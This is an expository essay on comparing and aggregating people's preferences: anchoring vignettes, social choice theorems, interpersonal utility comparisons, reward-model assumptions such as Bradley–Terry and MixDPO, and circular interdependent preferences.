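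King and colleagues tried this in 2002 with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. The Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than the Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election widely judged free and fair. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, the character in one of the vignettes. Adjusting the self-ratings for how people rated the vignettes reversed the order of the two countries. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education, the Chinese were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans before the adjustment and 0.36 below them after it.

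The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the invented people in the vignettes. This could fail if people who feel inferior to those in the vignettes demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that respondents understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. This could fail if some respondents took a vignette to be about elections and others took it to be about personal connections.

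King and colleagues tested the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure directly. Self-ratings in China and Slovakia were almost the same. After the correction, the Chinese respondents' eyesight was estimated to be 0.46 standard deviations worse than the Slovaks', and the eye chart tests also showed that it was worse. A person with normal vision could see from 10.8 metres what the average Chinese respondent could see from 6 metres. For Slovaks the figure was 8.0 metres.

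They also checked vignette equivalence by testing whether respondents ranked the five people in the intended order. On average respondents did, but the estimates suggest that individuals often didn't. Alison and Moses are 0.66 apart on the model's scale, while the random error in how a respondent perceives either of them has a standard deviation of 0.79. On those figures, more than a quarter of respondents would see Moses as having more say than Alison. The method is therefore much safer for comparing countries than for comparing Li with Carlos. Even if everyone ranked the five people as intended, the correction would be off if everyone in one country thought that all five had a little more say than readers elsewhere did.

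Later work has extended these checks. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* develops methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, while *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses vignettes to measure how differently people in nine European countries use a scale. Response consistency is harder to test because it requires independent evidence about the respondents, like that from the eye chart. For preferences, the closest equivalent is probably people's choices. A researcher could ask users how much they value short answers, correct their ratings with vignettes, and see whether the corrected ratings predict which answers they pick.

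### How well people know what others want

Someone who says "I like shorter answers than most people" can only be sure it's true if they know what most people like. Suppose Ines wants answers of 150 words and believes that most people want 300, when in fact most want 100. If she says she likes shorter answers than most people, she is sincere but wrong. An assistant that knew the true figure and trusted her would give her fewer than 100 words, which is further from what she wants than if she had said nothing.

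*Who Likes What?* (De Deyne and Perfors, 2025) measured how well people judge differences in preferences between groups. In the study, 505 students in Australia rated how much they liked 300 things, from fruit to professions. About half of the students then judged, for each item, whether men or women liked it more, and the others did the same for introverts and extraverts. Random guessing would be right half the time. Women judged gender differences correctly 66% of the time and men 64%, while judgements about extraversion were correct roughly 59 to 60% of the time. Accuracy was higher where the real difference was larger.

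On about 20% of the items, the students largely agreed but were wrong. Women, for example, thought that women liked apples more, although men had rated them higher. De Deyne and Perfors suggest that people may judge partly by association. Earlier ratings of words as masculine or feminine correlated 0.91 with the men's judgements and 0.86 with the women's, but only 0.70 with the actual differences in liking.

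The study probably makes people look somewhat worse at judging other people's tastes than they are. Men and women differed significantly on only about 40% of the items, so many of the others hardly had a right answer. The students' answers were also scored against the tastes of other students, whose average age was 20, but some of those answering may have been thinking of men and women in general. Ines's task is also slightly different, because she has to judge how she differs from most people rather than which of two groups likes something more.

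Listeners may also be too easily satisfied with what they hear. In four preregistered studies with 2,219 participants, Luo, Jung and Spiller (*It Takes Much More to Understand Me Than to Understand You*) found that people often consider someone else's stated preference more informative than their own. People also think that others' preferences can be predicted from less information than their own. This asymmetry did not change significantly when one study varied how people expressed their preferences. The studies measured only how informative a statement seems, so people may overestimate what they learn from others or underestimate what they reveal about themselves. If they overestimate what they learn, a developer who reads "I prefer brief answers" in a user's settings may stop asking questions too soon.

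### Ratings and pairwise choices as feedback

When users give feedback on an AI system, the same words and numbers can stand for different reactions. A lawyer who is used to ten-page memos and a nurse who reads on her phone between patients might both call an answer "too long", but the lawyer's answer may be five times the length of the nurse's. Or suppose two users rate answers out of 5. Vera gives a 4 only to the best answers, while Karim gives a 5 to anything without mistakes and a 4 when he is disappointed. If Vera rates one answer 4 and Karim rates another 4, the two answers will look equally good in the developer's records.

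The developer could subtract each user's average rating, so that Vera's 4 counts as high and Karim's as low. But Vera's ratings might be low because the system serves her worse, for example if she writes in a language it handles badly. Subtracting her average would then also hide the worse service.

Anchors could help, but they would need to be chosen carefully. If every user rated the same few answers, Vera and Karim could disagree because they have different standards or because they like different answers. King and colleagues' method avoids this ambiguity because Moses has the same amount of say whoever is rating him. A closer equivalent to their method would describe a user's experience and ask raters how satisfied that user is. For example, Sam found the figure he needed, but had to read two pages to get to it.

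Pairwise choices need no rating scale. If Vera would rate two answers 4 and 2, and Karim would rate them 5 and 4, both pick the first answer. Where each of them draws the line between a 4 and a 5 doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. The share of people who pick a 100-word answer over a 300-word one is therefore easier to compare between countries than an average rating for brevity. Heine and colleagues recommend forced choices with concrete options for much the same reason. They cite earlier research in which Chinese and American participants' ratings of values did not match what cultural experts predicted, while measurements of the same values through concrete scenarios did.

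Asking people to choose between two options avoids the need for a comparison class only if the options are concrete. *How are personality judgments made?* concludes that judgements of personality reflect only perceived standing relative to others, and its results were the same whether participants used a seven-point scale, allocated points or chose between two responses. A user choosing between "I like concise answers" and "I like thorough answers" still needs a comparison class for "concise" and "thorough", but a user choosing between two actual answers doesn't.

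However, pairwise choices leave out some of what ratings and comments can convey. Given answers of 300 and 500 words, a user who finds both far too long will pick the shorter one, and so will a user who wanted exactly 300 words. A comment that both were too long would distinguish the first user from the second, even if it didn't reveal the ideal length. A single choice also doesn't show how much the user cares.

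Developers can ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is, as Meta did for Llama 2. But each annotator then has to decide how big a difference counts as a strong preference, and two annotators may disagree about that as much as Vera and Karim disagree about what deserves a 4.

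## Comparing how strongly different people prefer things

Suppose seven annotators slightly prefer a short answer to a long one, and three strongly prefer the long one. A majority vote picks the short answer. But if each of the seven would gain 1 unit of utility from getting their way, and each of the three would gain 3, the long answer gives more total utility, 9 units to 7. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the utilitarian argument for majority rule assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximises total utility. Setting those weights requires a common unit for measuring different people's stakes, which we can't get from their choices.

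### Why choices leave the unit open

Ana's choices between drinks and gambles determine where juice lies between tea and coffee for her, but not how much she cares about any of them. Someone who cares ten times as much as Ana about every drink also cares ten times as much about every gamble over drinks, so they make the same choices she does.

Asking people what they would pay doesn't show whose preference is stronger. Suppose Ana would pay up to £3 to have coffee instead of tea, and Ben would pay up to £1 to have tea instead of coffee. This shows how much each of them values the preferred drink compared with money, but not whether £3 means more to Ana than £1 means to Ben. If Ana is much richer, it may mean less. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that schemes that measure strength of preference by willingness to pay favour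 the rich.

### What Arrow's theorem assumes

Arrow's theorem says that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

- universal domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have;
- ordering: the collective ranking is complete and transitive;
- weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
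- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two;
- non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except ordering. Suppose three people rank three drinks. The first prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, the second prefers juice to tea and tea to coffee, and the third prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice. Two of the three then prefer coffee to juice, two prefer juice to tea, and two prefer tea to coffee, so the collective preferences form a cycle.

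The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it treats "Ana prefers coffee more than Ben prefers tea" as meaningless. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using the richer utilities that come from gambles doesn't remove the problem if each person's utilities can still be rescaled separately. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes his remark that cardinality alone, meaning utilities of this richer kind, "seems to kill no dragons". The problem remains because independence restricts the rule to two options at a time, and Ana's utilities for two options are only two numbers. Rescaling can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, so the only information left is which option she prefers. The rule can't use the fact that juice lies 40% of the way from tea to coffee on Ana's scale, because that fact involves three options.

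Sen's framework assigns a number to each person's welfare under each option and specifies which changes to those numbers make no real difference. The fewer such changes there are, the more information the numbers contain, and the more rules become possible for combining them into a group ranking.

| What can be compared between people | Changes that make no difference | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
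| Nothing | Rescaling each person's numbers separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels: Ana is worse off than Ben | Any change that keeps the order of the numbers and is the same for everyone | Maximin: pick the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| Units: Ana gains twice as much as Ben loses | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same amount, and adding a separate constant for each person | Utilitarianism: pick the option with the highest total |
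| Zero points: Ana is below zero and Ben is above it | Any change for each person that keeps the order and leaves zero where it is | Head count: pick the option with the fewest people below zero |

Each kind of comparison permits a different rule. Maximin requires identifying who is worse off, but not whether Ana's loss is bigger than Ben's gain. A utilitarian rule needs a common unit for measuring gains and losses, and can be applied without knowing who started out worse off. The comparison of units is the one that matters for the conflict between the seven annotators and the three.

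Another way to escape the theorem is to drop independence but still use only rankings, as the Borda count does. But moving an option up one place in anyone's ranking adds the same amount to its score, which in effect treats one step in Ana's ranking as equal to one step in Ben's. Baccelli argues more generally that relaxing independence amounts to allowing some comparisons between people. If so, these two ways out of the theorem differ less than most social choice theorists think.

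### Equal ranges and equal variances

Choosing a common unit means choosing a weight for each person. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions if the individuals' and the group's preferences all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the group prefers whatever benefits someone and harms nobody. The theorem doesn't give the weights. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) discuss several methods they call structuralist, which derive the weights from the shape of each person's own utility function.

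The simplest way to compare how strongly different people prefer things is to give everyone the same range, so that each person's worst option has a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Another is to give everyone the same variance, by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. These two methods can give different results.

| | a: coast in June | b: mountains | c: city | d: coast in July |
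|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Total with equal variances | 2.24 | 2.42 | 0 | 2.12 |

Both sets of utilities run from 0 to 1, so equalizing their ranges leaves them unchanged. Adding them then gives Ana and Ben equal weight, and the coast in June wins. To equalize variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Ana's is 0.5, because she has two options at the top and two at the bottom, while Ben's is about 0.41, because three of his are at or near the bottom. Dividing turns her 1 into 2 and his 1 into 2.42, so his utilities count 1.21 times as much as hers, and the mountains win. The mountains win whenever Ben's utilities count more than 1.11 times as much as Ana's.

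The result also depends on which options are on the list. If the July trip is cancelled, the standard deviations become 0.47 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben, and with equal variances the coast in June now beats the mountains by 2.34 to 2.22, even though July was not going to win and neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind. With equal ranges, cancelling July makes no difference, but adding an option can. For example, a desert trip might be added that Ben likes exactly as much as the city, and that Ana likes less than the city by the same amount that she likes the coast more. The desert is then the bottom of Ana's scale, which puts the mountains and the city at 0.5, and the mountains beat the coast in June by 1.5 to 1.1.

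The other people involved make no difference to a person's scale under either method. Ana's would be the same whoever she travelled with.

Greaves and Lederman find problems with the method whether it counts only the options at hand or, to avoid depending on the list, every conceivable option. If only the options at hand count, and these are flavours of ice cream, then equal ranges imply that everyone has the same amount at stake, even if Kate cares about flavours far more than John does. If all conceivable options count, the method implies that the best and worst possible lives can't be further apart for one person than for another. It is also unclear which options count as possible. And choosing one method over the rest is arbitrary without an argument for it.

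Ana may also have a reason to lie. Under equal variances, someone who reports every middling option as either wonderful or terrible spreads out their reported utilities, which shrinks their scale. That discourages this kind of exaggeration, but Ana can instead report utilities that are less spread out, which enlarges her scale. If she pretends to like the coast in July no better than the city, the coast in June beats the mountains by 2.55 to 2.42.

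### Bargaining without a common unit

Ana and Ben could also settle the matter without any common unit. In the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, they measure each person's gain over what would happen if they failed to agree, and choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged.

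Suppose they go to the city if they can't agree, and are willing to draw lots. If they go to the coast in June with probability $p$ and to the mountains otherwise, Ana gains $p$ and Ben gains $0.1p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.9p$. The product $p(1-0.9p)$ is largest when $p$ is about 0.56. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution instead gives both people the same fraction of the most they could each gain. Here $p = 1 - 0.9p$, so $p$ is about 0.53.

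But the outcome now depends on what each of them could do to the other. Suppose Ben could spoil Ana's week in the city if they failed to agree, so that she would end up at −1 instead of 0. Nash's solution would then cut the chance of the coast from 56% to 6%, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's from 53% to 36%. Ana wants to go to the coast as much as before, and Ben is no keener on the mountains. Bargaining solutions can resolve a conflict without deciding whose preference is stronger, but they reward people who can make threats. (These calculations, like those for equal ranges and variances, assume that Ana's utilities don't already include some concern for Ben's, which would raise problems of its own.)

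### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi suggested that the comparison could also come from people's extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Clara, for example, might prefer being Ana on holiday at the coast to being Ben on holiday in the mountains. Being Ben includes having his love of mountains, so Clara is comparing their lives rather than where she would enjoy herself. If she can also rank gambles over such lives, her preferences yield a utility function that can be used to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses as well as their levels of utility.

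Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences. If that were true, we could use the ranking everyone shares to compare how well off people are, and adding or removing a holiday would not change the comparison. Greaves and Lederman report that philosophers working on the idea increasingly reject this assumption. If Clara would rather be Ana on the coast and Dev would rather be Ben in the mountains, somebody has to combine their rankings, which raises Arrow's problem again.

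The legal scholar Matthew Adler has proposed a cautious rule that counts one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. But if even one person rationally regards education as a curse, the rule can't rank an educated life above an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a country of any size, people will disagree about almost every pair of lives, so hardly any two could be compared.

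Greaves and Lederman prove that this problem is hard to avoid. They grant that some of Arrow's conditions are too strict for extended preferences. The combined ranking need not be complete, because some lives may be incomparable, and the rule need not work for irrational preferences. But suppose a rule respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike and meets the independence condition, and its strict rankings are transitive. Then, over any set of lives about which people could have sufficiently varied preferences, everyone has a veto. If Clara strictly prefers one life to another, the rule can never rank the second above the first. They call this the Spinelessness Theorem.

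They advise defenders of extended preferences to give up independence. The Borda count gives up independence, but they think it defeats the purpose, because anyone willing to use an option's position in a ranking as a measure of welfare could use its position in Ana's and Ben's ordinary rankings, without asking who would rather be whom. They find the Kemeny–Young rule a more promising starting point. It picks the collective ranking that conflicts with people's rankings on the fewest pairs, counted across everyone. However, it would need to be adapted to utilities, and they know of no worked-out version.

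Greaves and Lederman also doubt the whole approach. In a companion paper, *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018), they argue that extended preferences make better sense than critics suppose, but that a theory based on them will either contradict the ordinary view that a person's welfare depends on satisfying their own preferences, or yield too few comparisons, or take on other odd commitments.

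If we combine people's extended preferences, whether Ana's preference for the coast is stronger than Ben's for the mountains would depend partly on what Clara and Dev think, although neither is going on the holiday. If the rule for combining them gives up independence, as Greaves and Lederman advise, the answer may also depend on which other lives are being ranked.

### Whether a rough comparison is enough

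A sceptic can argue that there is no fact about whether Ana prefers something more strongly than Ben does. Every choice Ana will ever make fits infinitely many units for measuring her preferences equally well, and the same is true of Ben, so their choices can't determine a correct exchange rate between her units and his. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people have no scientific content, although he allowed that economists might need them as value judgements.

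Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, counters that people often make such comparisons. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, almost anyone would readily say that Zara is better off. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed all the other Romans' losses. People also compare themselves with their past or possible future selves, as when someone says she enjoys the piano more than she did as a teenager, or saves money because she expects to need it more later. Pivato regards these as comparisons between different minds, because a person's character and tastes can change a great deal over a lifetime.

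The comparison with one's past is perhaps the weakest of these examples, because Ana remembers being a teenager but has never been Ben. The case of Zara and Juan is also about who is better off, whereas the holiday depends on who has more to gain. Nero's case does concern gains and losses, and the answer seems just as obvious. This makes it hard to maintain that no comparison has an answer, though it doesn't show that every comparison has one.

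Pivato's proposal needs only the obvious comparisons between people. His model ranks some pairs of people's situations and leaves others unranked. Pivato's earlier paper distinguishes two readings of these gaps. There may be a complete ranking that nobody fully knows, or there may be no fact of the matter about how the unranked pairs compare. A sceptic about fine comparisons could accept the model on the second reading.

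Sen had earlier applied a similar idea to utilities. He let people's weights vary within limits and accepted only the rankings that hold for every weight in that range. In the holiday example, suppose we know only that Ben's utilities should count for between half as much as Ana's and the same as hers. The coast in June then wins, because the mountains win only if Ben's weight is more than 1.11 times Ana's. If the limits are half and double, the method can't rank the coast in June against the mountains, but the coast in June still beats the city and the coast in July, since neither Ana nor Ben likes those better. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* adds that the limits might be narrower for beings with similar minds than for those whose minds differ more.

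Rough comparisons of preference strength could settle some conflicts between users of an AI system. If a blind user's screen reader cannot make sense of tables, and other users find tables slightly neater, the blind user plainly has more at stake. If two users want answers of different lengths, it may be impossible to tell who has more at stake. Even the first comparison requires knowing about the screen reader, and a record of clicks would not include that.

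### Consistency as the unit in reward models

The unit of Bradley–Terry scores reflects how reliably people choose, so a developer who pools many people's choices in effect treats consistency as strength of preference. Suppose each person $i$ has their own utilities $u_i$ and picks answer A over answer B with probability

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)]\big).$$

The number $\beta_i$ measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. Doubling $\beta_i$ and halving the difference in utility leaves the probability of each choice the same, so we cannot infer the two separately from the person's choices. The standard model in effect sets $\beta_i$ to 1 for everyone.

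Another way to set a common scale is to use the randomness in each person's choices as the unit. If the model is correct, this scale doesn't depend on which options are listed or on other people's preferences, which is an advantage over equal ranges and equal variances. But it depends on how carefully people read, how tired they are and how well they know the subject. When someone chooses more consistently on one question than on another, they may well care more about it, but when one person chooses more consistently than another person, it may only be because they paid more attention.

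For example, Ana picks answer A over answer B 95% of the time because she can see that it is slightly better written, though she would be content with either. Ben needs B because A leaves out a step that he can't work out for himself, but he reads in a hurry and picks B only 70% of the time. If we fit scores to each person's choices separately, A is ahead by 2.94 for Ana and B is ahead by 0.85 for Ben, so adding the scores would favour A.

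Pooling the choices also favours A, though by a smaller margin. If both make the same number of comparisons, A wins 62.5% of them, and the best-fitting gap is 0.51. If Ben makes four comparisons for every one of Ana's, A's share falls to 43% and B moves ahead. So the pooled score depends on how consistently people choose and how often they are asked, and neither shows how much Ben needs the missing step. (Research on what social choice theorists call distortion measures how much total utility a group can lose in this way.)

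Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to relax the assumption that everyone's preferences are equally strong. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. If $\Delta r$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss for each comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$. Developers usually fix one $\beta$, often 0.1, for all comparisons. MixDPO instead treats $\beta$ as a random quantity, learns its distribution along with the model, and averages over it:

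$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big].$$

If the learned distribution is narrow, this is almost the same as ordinary DPO. A wide distribution means some choices follow the scores closely and others only loosely. The idea comes from mixed logit models, which economists have long used to study consumers who differ in their sensitivity to price and other features.

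Imai and colleagues trained two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama3.2-1B, on three sets of human choices. One of these, PRISM, has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. They report that overall performance improved by 11.2 points for Pythia-2.8B, and that gains were largest where the inferred strengths varied most. On PRISM, they also measured how much more probable the trained model made chosen answers than rejected ones. This margin was larger than with ordinary DPO when averaged over groups defined by traits such as age, gender and education, with each group counting equally, but about the same when averaged over all comparisons.

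The larger margins for small groups are encouraging, but a margin can grow because the model spreads all its scores further apart, without ranking more pairs correctly. MixDPO also can't show that Ben has more at stake than Ana, because it learns one distribution of $\beta$ for the whole dataset, not a value for each person. And since $\beta$ is always positive, it affects how closely choices follow the scores but not which answer is more likely to be chosen, so a population split evenly between two groups with strong, opposite preferences still produces a gap of zero between the two answers' scores.

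Averaging over $\beta$ also changes how much each choice affects training. Suppose someone picks an answer that the model scores 4 points below the other one. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, this choice pushes the score gap towards that person's view with a strength of 0.98 (the slope of the loss). If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, which also averages 1, the strength is only 0.14. This helps if the person clicked carelessly, but the same choice would count for just as little if it came from someone who firmly disagrees with the majority. Showing both people the same pair on another day would help to tell them apart, since the one who firmly disagrees should pick the same answer again, but it would not show how much the answer matters to either of them.

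## When what one person wants depends on what others want

Adding up Ana's and Ben's utilities for a holiday only makes sense if each of them has definite utilities. It isn't obvious that they do if Ana enjoys the coast more when Ben is happy there and his happiness depends on hers. Preferences that depend on other people are common, and most are as easy to define as a liking for coffee. But some combinations are contradictory, and others don't determine what anyone wants.

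### Relative income, shared money and popular songs

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income, giving up $50,000 a year to earn more than other people. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in holiday time.

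The choice was hypothetical, though, and some respondents may not have believed that prices would be the same in both cases. If everyone else earned $200,000, someone earning $100,000 might well be unable to afford a house near a good school. A respondent who chose the smaller income for that reason wanted to be able to buy the house, rather than to earn more than other people.

Experiments with real money are harder to explain this way. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, who either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer almost nothing. *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005), a survey of the economic literature, reports that in typical experiments more than half of proposers offer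 between 40 and 50% of the sum, and offers below 20% are rare. Responders regularly reject positive offers, and they reject small ones more often than large ones.

Suppose the sum is £10 and the responder is spiteful, so that each pound the proposer gets is as bad for her as losing 25p of her own. An offer of £1 is then worth £1 − 0.25 × £9 = −£1.25 to her, so she rejects it. She accepts only offers of at least £2. But Sobel points out that spite cannot explain everything, because a spiteful proposer would give nothing in a version where the responder has to accept, and some of the generosity in these games seems genuine. Several economists have therefore proposed that people care about inequality, valuing another person's gains when they are ahead of that person and resenting them when they are behind.

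All such models have to specify whose money a person cares about. Most count only the other participants and only the money at stake in the game. Sobel asks why a responder who dislikes inequality wouldn't also consider the proposer's wealth outside the laboratory, or the wealth of the experimenter who is paying them. She could even keep all her winnings during the game and give them to somebody poorer afterwards. So a preference about other people depends on a reference population, which the researcher often chooses without asking the person.

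Other people's choices can also affect preferences that have nothing to do with money. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight groups and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. When visitors could see these counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits, and different songs became hits in different groups. The songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the eight groups, and the worst rarely did well, but it was hard to predict how the rest would do.

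### Wanting something else, or learning what is good

The music experiment doesn't show that anyone's taste in music changed. Few visitors will have listened to all 48 songs, and a high download count is a reason to try a song first. Suppose Lena only wants songs that sound good to her and uses the counts to decide what to play, while Jonas wants to know the songs that everybody is talking about. Both will download popular songs more often when they can see the counts, but only Jonas has an interdependent preference.

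To tell Lena and Jonas apart, one could let both hear every song in full and then change how popular the songs are. Lena would have little left to learn from the counts and should keep her ranking, while Jonas should switch to the new hits. In a follow-up experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the order of the counts for some visitors, so that the least popular song seemed the most popular. Most songs then gained or lost real downloads in line with the false counts, though the very best recovered over time. The counts strongly affected behaviour, but the visitors didn't know they were false. Lena would have been misled too, so the result cannot distinguish her from Jonas.

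The ultimatum game does better here, because a responder who turns down £1 has nothing to learn about the value of a pound. She can still learn something about the proposer. In a model by David Levine that Sobel describes, people care more about the money of those who are themselves generous. Person $i$ maximises

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i \alpha_j}{1+\beta_i}\, x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the person's own money, $\alpha_i$ is how altruistic the person is, and $\beta_i$ is how far the other person's altruism matters. Suppose Ana has an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.5. If she thinks Ben's $\alpha$ is 0.8, she values a pound for him at 40p of her own. If a mean offer convinces her that his $\alpha$ is −0.4, she no longer cares whether he gets it. Her formula stayed the same throughout, and only her opinion of Ben changed. Someone who saw her turn from helping Ben to ignoring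 him might easily conclude that her preferences had changed.

### Where the circle begins

None of the models so far is circular. If Ana cares about Ben's money and he cares about hers, both can work out how good a split is from the two amounts. If Ana gets £6 and Ben gets £4, and each values a pound for the other at 50p, Ana's utility is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 and Ben's is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Levine's model is not circular either, because the weight Ana gives Ben's money depends on $\alpha_j$, a fixed trait of his, and not on the weight he gives hers.

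A circle appears when Ana cares about how satisfied Ben is, and his satisfaction depends on hers. Write $v_i$ for the benefit that person $i$ gets directly, such as the pleasure of a good meal, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that $i$ gives to $j$'s utility. A positive weight means sympathy, and a negative one ill will. Then

$$u_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} u_j, \quad \text{or, for everyone at once,} \quad u = v + Wu.$$

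Moving $Wu$ to the left gives $(I - W)u = v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $I - W$ has an inverse, there is exactly one solution,

$$u = (I - W)^{-1} v.$$

Suppose Ana's direct benefit is 1, Ben's is 2, and each gives the other's utility a weight of $w$. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$u_{\text{Ana}} = \frac{1 + 2w}{1 - w^2}, \qquad u_{\text{Ben}} = \frac{2 + w}{1 - w^2}.$$

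With a weight of 0.5, Ana's utility is about 2.67 and Ben's about 3.33. We can also reach these numbers step by step, starting with the direct benefits, 1 and 2. We first add half of the other person's number to each direct benefit, which raises Ana's utility to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and Ben's to 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. We then repeat the calculation with the new numbers. Each cell of the table lists Ana's utility first, then Ben's.

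| Step | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 2.5 | 3, 3 | 3.4, 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.25, 3 | 4, 5 | 4.84, 6.08 |
| 3 | 2.5, 3.13 | 6, 6 | 8.30, 7.81 |
| 4 | 2.56, 3.25 | 7, 8 | 10.37, 11.96 |
| Formula | 2.67, 3.33 | no solution | −7.73, −7.27 |

With a weight of 1, Ana's utility has to be 1 more than Ben's, and his has to be 2 more than hers, which is impossible. With a weight of 1.2, the formula makes both utilities negative, even though both people get something they enjoy and wish each other well. Raising Ana's direct benefit from 1 to 2 would lower both utilities to −10. Meanwhile, the step-by-step numbers grow without limit instead of approaching the formula's answer. David Pearce described this problem in 1983 with a weight of 2, and Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call the corresponding solution absurd.

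### When the linear model gives a meaningful answer

The steps in the table add up the series $v + Wv + W^2v + \dots$, in which $Wv$ is each person's reaction to the others' direct benefits, $W^2v$ is the reaction to those reactions, and so on. The series converges to the formula's answer, whatever the direct benefits are, if and only if the spectral radius of $W$ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it measures how fast repeated reactions grow or shrink in the long run. If it is below 1 and no weight is negative, an increase in one person's direct benefit cannot lower anyone's utility.

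For two people who give each other weights $a$ and $b$, the condition is that $ab$ lies between −1 and 1. Ana may care about Ben's utility more than she cares about her own direct benefit, as long as Ben cares little enough about her utility. In larger groups, the condition holds if, for every person, the absolute values of their weights add up to less than 1. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies well-behaved systems using a more general version of this test, known as the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices.

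A level of mutual concern that is harmless in a couple can cause problems in a larger group. If everyone in a group of $n$ people gives everyone else a weight of $w$, the spectral radius is $(n-1)w$. A weight of 0.5 works for two people, but with three people the equations have no solution if their direct benefits are positive. With eleven people, each weight has to be below 0.1 to keep the spectral radius below 1.

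The weights also depend on the units of utility, which people's choices don't determine. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by ten, Ana's weight on his utility has to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and his weight on hers has to rise from 0.5 to 5. "Ana gives Ben's utility half the weight of her own benefit" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units. *Preferences, Interdependent*, an encyclopedia entry, lists this need for comparisons between people as one of four limitations of interdependent preferences. Changing the units doesn't change Ana's ranking of the outcomes. It also leaves the product of the two weights at 0.25, so whether the system has a meaningful solution doesn't depend on the units.

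Ill will can make a circle easier to solve. Suppose Ana gives Ben's utility a weight of 2, and Ben, who resents her, gives hers a weight of −1. With direct benefits of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, the only solution is a utility of about 1.67 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben, and raising either person's direct benefit raises that person's own utility. But the product of the weights is −2, so if they keep reacting to each other step by step, their utilities swing up and down by growing amounts. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives a weaker condition that covers this case. For two people, it requires only that the product of the weights, $ab$, is less than 1, which rules out strong mutual love and strong mutual hatred but allows strong feelings in opposite directions.

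The right condition depends on what the steps represent. If they are only a way of calculating the answer, their failure doesn't matter, because another method works. If they describe two people watching each other's moods, Ana and Ben would never arrive at 1.67 and 0.33, and even if they did, the slightest misjudgement would drive them away.

One person's utility need not depend linearly on another's, and when it doesn't, there can be more than one solution. Ray and Vohra repeat an example in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, much as a devoted couple might be happy together or miserable together in the same circumstances. Even someone who knew everything about the couple's circumstances and how they feel about each other couldn't tell how happy they are.

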